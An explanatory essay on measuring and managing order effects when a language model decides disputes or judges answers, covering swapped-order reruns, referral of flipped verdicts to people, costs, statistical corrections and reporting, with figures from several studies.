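A model can decide the same file again in an empty context, with the parties' pages in reverse order. A judge who rehears a case remembers the first hearing. A retrial usually has a different judge or jury, and the witnesses have had months to forget or rehearse, so if the outcome changes, nobody can tell whether order played a part. Researchers rerun cases on models to measure order effects, but an agency could do it in every case and refer the cases in which the verdict changes to a person.

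### The procedure

For the roof dispute, it would work like this:

1. Before seeing any verdict, the agency decides what may change places. The two parties' pages may, because each makes sense on its own. Dated events stay in sequence, and a reply stays after the argument it answers.
2. The model decides the case in both orders, in separate contexts and with the same settings.
3. The model decides it once more in one of those orders, with nothing changed, which measures the repeat noise.
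4. If every run names the same party, the agency accepts that verdict, or passes it on as a recommendation where the law requires a person to decide.
5. If the runs disagree, a person decides the case.

Small details of the prompt can spoil the comparison. A question such as "Who should win, the roofer or the homeowner?" also lists the parties in an order, so the agency should reverse that list along with the pages. Otherwise a preference for the first name in the question would affect both runs equally, and the swap would not reveal it. The model should also name the winner instead of answering "the first party", because that phrase refers to a different party in each run.

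Suttle and Lillis discarded 35 trials, about 0.15% of the total, because the model had not clearly named a winner. They also noticed that the winner named on the last line occasionally contradicted the reasoning above it. An agency cannot discard a case, so a person should decide cases like these too.

Researchers often score a disagreement between the two orders as a tie, as *Judging the Judges* does, but a court has to name a winner. Treating the disagreement as the claimant's failure to meet the burden of proof would turn the model's instability into a rule against claimants. The burden of proof concerns whether the evidence is strong enough, and a person who reads the file may find that it clearly is.

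### Two sets of reasons for the person

Once the person who takes over has read the file and written down a provisional view, they should see the draft reasons from both orders. Seeing only one draft would pull them towards one party, and the agency would determine which party by choosing which run to show.

Two opposing sets of reasons can also show which fact the outcome depends on. The model might write in one run that an exceptional storm explains the leak, and in the other that the homeowner complained of damp a week before the storm. The person then knows to check the date of that complaint. This is inferred from the anchoring experiments, which did not compare one draft with two. The order of the two sets should also vary between cases, in case people favour whichever side they read first, as readers of AI debates may have done in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

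### What it costs

On split appeals, swapping the order of the parties changed 11% to 18% of verdicts by the larger commercial models. At a flip rate of 15%, 1,000 cases would need 2,000 runs and 150 referrals to a person. Running one of the orders again in every case would bring the total to 3,000 runs. If 5% of verdicts change on a repeat, this would also lead to at most 50 more referrals, and fewer if the repeats mostly catch cases the swap already caught. It makes sense to refer both kinds of disagreement, because losing by chance is as good a reason to complain as losing because of the order.

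The person's time will probably cost more than the extra runs. If each review takes an hour, 150 referrals take 150 hours, while deciding every case by hand would take 1,000 hours.

The benefit depends on how well people decide the referred cases. If a case has one right answer and the verdict flips, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so a model that hears the case in one randomly chosen order is right half the time. If people decide a share $h$ of these cases correctly and the flip rate is $f$, referral raises overall accuracy by

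$$f\left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With a flip rate of 15% and people who are right 80% of the time, the gain is 4.5 percentage points, or 45 more correct decisions in 1,000. If people are right only 60% of the time, because the cases are hard for them too, the gain falls to 15 more correct decisions in 1,000.

A better prompt can reduce referrals. *Judging the Judges* tested Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, on pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. With a minimal prompt, 32.8% of comparisons ended in a tie, either because the orders disagreed or because the model called the answers equal. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria lowered this to 12.5%. Agreement with human preferences also rose, from 58.8% to 69.5%, so the new prompt did more than make the model consistent.

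In the same study, judging in both orders lowered five models' agreement with the reference by 1.5 to 11.1 points on pairs in which one answer was clearly better. This is weak evidence against swapping, because a tie counted as an error, so a model was marked wrong whenever it was right in one order and wrong in the other. Under the referral procedure, those cases would go to a person, who would probably find many of them easy.

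### Five exhibits instead of two pages

Five exhibits can be arranged in 120 orders, but the agency does not need to run them all. It can start with ABCDE and keep moving the first exhibit to the end, which gives BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD. Across these five orders, each exhibit appears once in every position.

Even with the rotations, exhibit A comes before exhibit B in four of the five orders, so if A belongs to the roofer and B to the homeowner, the homeowner usually has the later exhibit. Adding the reverse of each order fixes this imbalance. Each exhibit then appears twice in each position, and A comes before B in five of the ten orders.

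In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) applied this ten-order design to a different kind of list, the score descriptions in a grading prompt. Six open models graded texts from 1 to 5. The researchers rotated the descriptions, so a model with no position bias would choose each place in the list 20% of the time. When Gemma-3-27B graded news summaries, it chose the last place 31% of the time and the first place 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first place instead.

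Averaging the grades over ten orders brought them closer to human ratings, mainly for the models with a strong bias. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of that improvement and over five gave 87%, while averaging ten runs in the same order gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. An agency with many exhibits could therefore draw a few orders at random, provided it sets their number in advance and does not keep drawing until it likes the result.

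Verdicts are harder to combine than grades. The cautious rule is to refer the case to a person unless all the runs agree, but testing more orders then leads to more referrals. A majority rule refers fewer cases, but it hides that the losing side would have won in some orders.

### What a surviving verdict is worth

A verdict that stays the same after a swap was not affected by that particular change of order, but it may still be wrong. For example, a model that always found for the agency would have a flip rate of zero.

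In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four small open models judge 534 pairs of answers in both orders. The pairs came from JudgeBench, a difficult test with a known correct choice for each pair. Swapping the answers changed 31% to 50% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Verdicts that stayed the same were correct 60% to 69% of the time. When the verdict changed, the one given in the original order was correct 47% to 51% of the time.

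The error rate among flipped verdicts has to be near 50%, since one of the two orders is always right. The 31% to 40% error rate among surviving verdicts is more informative. Larger models should do much better, and a benefits claim may be easier than a JudgeBench question, so an agency needs its own figure, which it can get by sending a random sample of accepted cases to people who do not know what the model decided.

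Some verdicts stay the same in both orders by luck. If a model is effectively tossing a coin on a case, two runs, one in each order, will agree half the time. Four runs, two in each order, will all agree only one time in eight, so extra runs catch more of these cases. Extra runs would not have helped with the models that Shaik and colleagues tested, because the settings removed chance from their answers. Repeating the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 of them.

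Extra runs also don't correct a bias that favors the same party in either order. *Judging the Judges* tested five models on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other formatted with headings and lists. With the order balanced, four of the models strongly preferred the formatted version. On a subset of the pairs, these four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. If the roofer's lawyer submits a neatly formatted page and the homeowner sends a plain letter, a model with this preference may find for the roofer in both orders.

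Awuni and colleagues found that judges were also biased toward answers written by models from their own family, giving them about 7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. This could matter if one party drafts its argument with the same model that decides the case.

Awuni and colleagues averaged the results from the two orders, so a pair on which the judge reversed its verdict counted as half a win for each side. This cancels a consistent preference for one position, but it also discards any real difference between the answers in those pairs. An agency that averaged probabilities the same way could hide a reversal. If a model gives the roofer a 70% chance of being right in one order and 40% in the other, the average is 55%, so the roofer wins and nobody learns that the order changed the outcome.

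### Removing the comparison

The simplest way to avoid an order effect between two sides is to have a model score each side's page in a separate context and pick the side with the higher score. Reward models, which developers train to score single answers, usually work this way. Lukassen and colleagues point out that tests based on swapping answers do not apply to them.

Scoring each submission separately suits grading essays or code better than deciding disputes. A model given only the roofer's page cannot take into account that the homeowner has already answered its main point. It might also give both pages four out of five, which would leave the dispute undecided.

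The order of the scoring criteria can also affect scores. Xu and colleagues had models score several qualities of a text, such as coherence and relevance, in one answer, and rotated the list of qualities. The average score for a quality changed by up to 0.80 points on the five-point scale, depending on its place in the list. Telling models to ignore the order of the score descriptions barely changed their position bias. Giving them two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

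### Correcting the verdict with statistics

Suppose a model puts the odds in the roofer's favour at 9 to 1 when the roofer's page comes first. Zhang and colleagues show why nobody can correct that figure on its own. A strong case and a strong preference for the first place would look the same. If the odds fall to 1 to 1 when the page comes second, the two can be separated. Let $m$ be the odds on the merits and $k$ the multiplier for coming first. Then

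$$mk = 9 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{m}{k} = 1,$$

which gives $m = 3$ and $k = 3$. Without the effect of position, the model would favour the roofer by 3 to 1. Their method also estimates how uncertain each verdict is, and an agency could use that estimate to decide which cases to refer.

The correction assumes that a model's bias toward a position is equally strong in every case. For a model like GPT-5.1, whose reversals on split appeals went in both directions almost equally often, the estimated multiplier would be close to 1 and the method would correct almost nothing.

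Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) use a similar correction in *DIAL* to rank chatbots. They collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 models, and the corrected results remained stable even when only 5% of the comparisons used the reverse order. The models' preferences still differed from people's after the correction, so the method also uses a limited number of human comparisons. A ranking can draw on thousands of comparisons of the same few chatbots, but a litigant usually has one case, so the approach is better suited to finding a bias across a caseload than to deciding a particular dispute.

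### Predicting flips from inside the model

An operator that could predict which verdicts would flip could skip the second run for the rest. Shaik and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity just before it gave its verdict, and trained a simple statistical classifier on it to predict flips. Given one verdict that would flip and one that would not, the classifier rated the first as more likely to flip 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. It did better than a prediction based on the model's stated confidence, the probabilities of the two verdicts, the lengths of the answers and the choice itself. The classifiers also worked on a second set of questions without retraining.

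For a rough estimate of the savings, suppose 150 of 1,000 verdicts would flip, the risk scores follow bell curves, and the agency reruns only the riskier half of its cases in the swapped order. The best of the four classifiers would catch about 135 of the flips and the worst about 97, compared with 75 if the agency chose the cases at random. The agency would avoid 500 runs but miss 15 to 53 flips, depending on the classifier. That could be reasonable for a company ranking chatbots, but it is harder to justify to a claimant. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models do not offer.

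### Changing attention so that order cannot matter

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, describe a more direct remedy called PINE. It changes the two parts of a model that make order matter, causal masking and position encoding, so that swapping two answers no longer affects the result. Like the flip classifiers, it requires access to the model itself. Ma and colleagues applied it to Qwen1.5-32B, now an old model.

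For adjudication, the operator would have to mark which parts of the file have no meaningful order, because the order of some events matters, such as the complaint coming before the storm. Removing order effects would also remove a useful warning. A close case whose verdict would have flipped in an ordinary model would get the same verdict every time, so the agency would need another way to identify close cases for referral, such as the probability the model assigns to its verdict.

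### Panels that debate and panels that vote

When several models decide a case together, the result depends on how they do it. Ma and colleagues had one model judge two answers and a second criticise its judgment. The first could then revise its verdict. This made verdicts more sensitive to the order of the answers in every pairing they tested. When DeepSeek-V3 debated with a copy of itself, the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped rose from 17.9% to 28.5% in the first round, and two more rounds did not bring it back down.

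The critic's prompt may explain part of this. It encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, so even a judge that had reached the right answer faced an argument against it.

In the other arrangement, which worked better, several models judged separately and a further model read their judgments before giving its own. Verdicts tended to be less consistent than a single model's when there were only two judges. With four judges, GPT-4o-mini as the final judge changed 14.6% of its verdicts on one set of questions after the order was swapped, compared with 20.7% when it judged alone.

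The choice of judges on a panel can also change the result. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of four model families with panels in which one judge came from the same family as the model that wrote one of the two answers. The two kinds of panel picked different winners in 18.5% of comparisons. An agency that uses a panel should therefore choose its members before it sees the cases, and should still run the whole panel in both orders.

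### What to publish

An agency that decides claims with a model should publish its flip rate, its repeat noise, the share of cases it refers to people and its results on close cases. It needs to define close cases without using the model. If it called a case close whenever the verdict flipped, the flip rate on close cases would be 100% by definition. Before launch, it could take 1,000 past claims, have two officers decide each one separately, and count a claim as close if they disagreed. The results might look like this:

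| | All claims | Close claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Verdict changed after a swap | 150 (15%) | 40 (40%) | 110 (12%) |
| Verdict changed on a repeat | 50 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 30 (3%) |
| Referred to a person | 170 (17%) | 48 (48%) | 122 (14%) |

The overall flip rate of 15% would greatly understate the risk for someone with a close claim. A tester could also easily lower the rate by adding simple claims to the test.

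Publishing only how often the answer in each position won would hide even more. Yagubyan found that GPT-4.1-mini had no significant overall preference for the first answer across 29 questions, but reported significant position effects on 24 of the individual questions.

The agency should add the results of its random checks on accepted verdicts, with the margin of error. If people disagreed with the model in 8 of 100 checks, the true disagreement rate could be from about 4% to 15%. The agency should also report how often each kind of party wins, since a model that always favoured landlords over tenants would look perfectly stable in the table.

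These figures apply only to the model, prompt and settings that produced them. If the provider retires the model, as happened with Gemini 3 Pro during the research on split appeals, the agency would have to repeat its test before using the replacement on new claims.
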